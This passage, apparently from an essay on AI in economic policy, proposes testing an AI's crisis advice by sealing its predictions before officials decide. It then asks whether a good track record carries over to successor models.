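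In a real crisis, an AI could receive the same papers as the officials at the same time and seal its advice before they decided. It should also predict the effect of each option, for example that guaranteeing all deposits would cut withdrawals by 80% by Tuesday. The prediction for the option the officials chose would then prove right or wrong. Repeating this over several crises in different countries would show whether the AI understood panics better than the officials did.

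It might take twenty years for several crises to occur, and developers now replace their models within months. By then, the AI with the good record would be out of date, and a government would have to decide whether that record was evidence of how the AI's successor would perform.
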